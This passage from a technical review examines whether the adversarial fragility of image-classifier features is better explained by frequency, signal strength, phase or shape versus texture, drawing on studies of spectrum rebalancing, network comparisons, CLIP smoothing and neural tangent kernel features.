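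Their proposed remedy was to rebalance the spectrum of every image, giving each band a share of power proportional to the logarithm of its original power. This strengthens fine detail and weakens coarse structure. Adversarial training of an 18-layer network on rebalanced CIFAR-10 images raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.9% to 55.9% and accuracy without an attack from 83.5% to 89.2%.

The result fits the explanation that features are fragile when they are faint, because amplifying the high frequencies strengthened the detail while the attack limit stayed at 8/255. If high frequencies were fragile in themselves, amplifying them should have reduced robustness. This reading assumes that the limit applied to the rebalanced images. If an attacker altered the original photograph instead, rebalancing would amplify the perturbation along with the detail, so the gain in robustness might not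 extend to ordinary photographs. The result still favours faintness over high frequency as the reason features are fragile.

### Correlations across networks

Several studies report that networks which rely more on low frequencies are more robust. This correlation between networks does not show that the low-frequency features within a network are more robust than its high-frequency ones. Suppose network A has features with mean frequencies of 4 and 6 cycles, and reversing them takes perturbations of size 1.0 and 1.2, respectively. Network B has features at 8 and 10 cycles, which take perturbations of size 0.5 and 0.7. Network A uses lower frequencies and is more robust, but in each network the higher-frequency feature is more robust. Adversarial training could produce this pattern because it changes the frequencies a network uses and also shrinks its response to perturbations in general.

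*Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* tests how widely the correlation across networks holds. It compares 48 networks that share the same 50-layer design but were trained differently. It measures a network's low-frequency bias by dividing its accuracy on low-passed images by its accuracy on unfiltered images, averaged over four filters. It measures high-frequency bias the same way, using high-pass filters.

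Across all 48 networks, a stronger low-frequency bias was associated with higher adversarial robustness but not with most other kinds of generalization. Among the adversarially trained networks, robustness rose with low-frequency bias up to a point, then fell. High-frequency bias was associated with better accuracy on ordinary, corrupted and redrawn images but worse adversarial robustness. The study concludes that no single bias explains generalization. It cannot establish cause and effect, because its adversarially trained networks shared all settings except those of the attack.

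The study also repeated the noise-masking test of Subramanian and colleagues, but scaled each network's accuracy by its accuracy without noise. The adversarially trained networks then had some of the narrowest channels, whereas the original test had linked robustness to wider ones. Rescaling accuracy reversed the correlation, so the correlation is a poor basis for claims about features.

In *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) found a case in which the usual relation between networks reverses. They smoothed the nonlinear steps inside CLIP by varying amounts, then trained it further on image classification. To measure its sensitivity to a frequency band, they gradually mixed that band of one photograph into another and added up the changes in the network's output. In a 50-layer version, the smoothest setting reduced high-frequency sensitivity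 from 2.06 to 1.33 and low-frequency sensitivity only slightly, from 3.28 to 3.22.

Models with the stronger low-frequency preference did better on unfamiliar kinds of images and against perturbations made for other networks, but models with the weaker preference were more robust to direct attacks such as PGD. Mixing two photographs changes an image much more than an adversarial perturbation does, which may be why lower sensitivity by this measure did not protect against direct attacks. The relation between frequency and robustness also need not be monotonic, as Shao and colleagues point out. In their networks, less reliance on the fairly coarse band from 7 to 14 cycles went with greater robustness.

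### Rival predictors

#### Signal strength

The best evidence for signal strength comes from Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*. They use a theoretical result about extremely wide networks trained in very small steps. Such a network behaves like a kernel machine, which classifies a new image by its similarity to the training images. The similarity is the neural tangent kernel,

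Θ(x, x′) = ∇_w f(x) · ∇_w f(x′),

where w stands for the network's weights. It measures how much a training step on one image changes the output for another. Standard linear algebra splits the kernel into components, each with an eigenvalue that gives its strength, and the network's prediction is a sum of one feature per component.

This gives a complete list of features for a nonlinear network, which work on frequency has lacked. Tsilivis and Kempe measured each feature's accuracy as a classifier, with and without an attack. In a task with CIFAR-10 cars and planes, the robust features were overwhelmingly those with the largest eigenvalues, which the network also learns first. The pattern was similar across architectures. They could also display useful but non-robust features directly.

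Their test of robustness is lenient because it counts a feature as non-robust only if an attack reduces its accuracy to about zero. A classifier built from the robust features alone was still not robust. *Robust Feature Inference* (2023) proves that the kernel features with the largest eigenvalues are more robust.

The theory describes networks whose kernel stays fixed during training, but the kernels of practical networks change. Tsilivis and Kempe found that adversarial training changes them quickly, producing new features and giving the robust ones far more weight. Within these limits, strength satisfies the ranking condition better than frequency has been shown to. It also accounts for the pooled feature, whose strength is 10 even though each of its parts is faint.

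#### Phase

Features that depend on phase, and therefore on where edges lie, might differ in robustness from features that depend on amplitude alone. No experiment described here compares the two. Simple geometry suggests that the phase of a weak wave is easier to change than that of a strong one. Shifting the crests of a wave of l2 size A by an angle θ takes a perturbation of size 2A · sin(θ/2). Under the CIFAR-10 assumptions above, a 15-cycle wave has a size of about 0.13 per colour channel, so a perturbation of 0.26 per channel is enough to reverse it. A perturbation of the same size shifts the crests of a one-cycle wave, which has a size of about 2, by only seven or eight degrees.

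#### Texture and shape

Shape and texture do not always correspond to low and high frequencies, although people often treat shape as low-frequency and robust, and texture as high-frequency and fragile. In the comparison of 48 networks, low-frequency bias and shape bias had a rank correlation of 0.66, with large exceptions. A network trained on images with altered textures had a shape bias of 0.81 and a low-frequency bias of 0.56, while the ordinary network had a shape bias of only 0.21 but a higher low-frequency bias of 0.63. Among the adversarially trained networks, the most robust had a shape bias of around 0.5, balanced between shape and texture.

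Krishnamachari and colleagues tested the link to large-scale layout more directly. They trained networks with a penalty on gradient power outside a chosen frequency band, then cut CIFAR-10 test images into four squares and shuffled the squares. An ordinary network still classified 66.5% of these images correctly. A network trained to be sensitive to low frequencies scored 43.2% and an adversarially trained one scored 45.2%, so both depended more on the overall layout. But a network trained to be sensitive to middle frequencies and one trained to be equally sensitive to all frequencies each scored 46.8%, so dependence on layout is evidently not specific to low frequencies.

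Shape bias, like low-frequency bias, describes a whole network's choices, so it does not identify which features inside the network are fragile. The kernel features of Tsilivis and Kempe offer the most direct way to identify them, because their usefulness, robustness and strength have already been measured. Each feature also has a gradient with respect to the image, and a Fourier transform of that gradient would give the feature's mean frequency. Comparing features of similar strength would then show whether frequency predicts fragility beyond what strength already predicts. Frequency and strength are correlated in photographs, but repeating the comparison on images with reversed spectra, where high-frequency waves are the strongest, would separate their effects.
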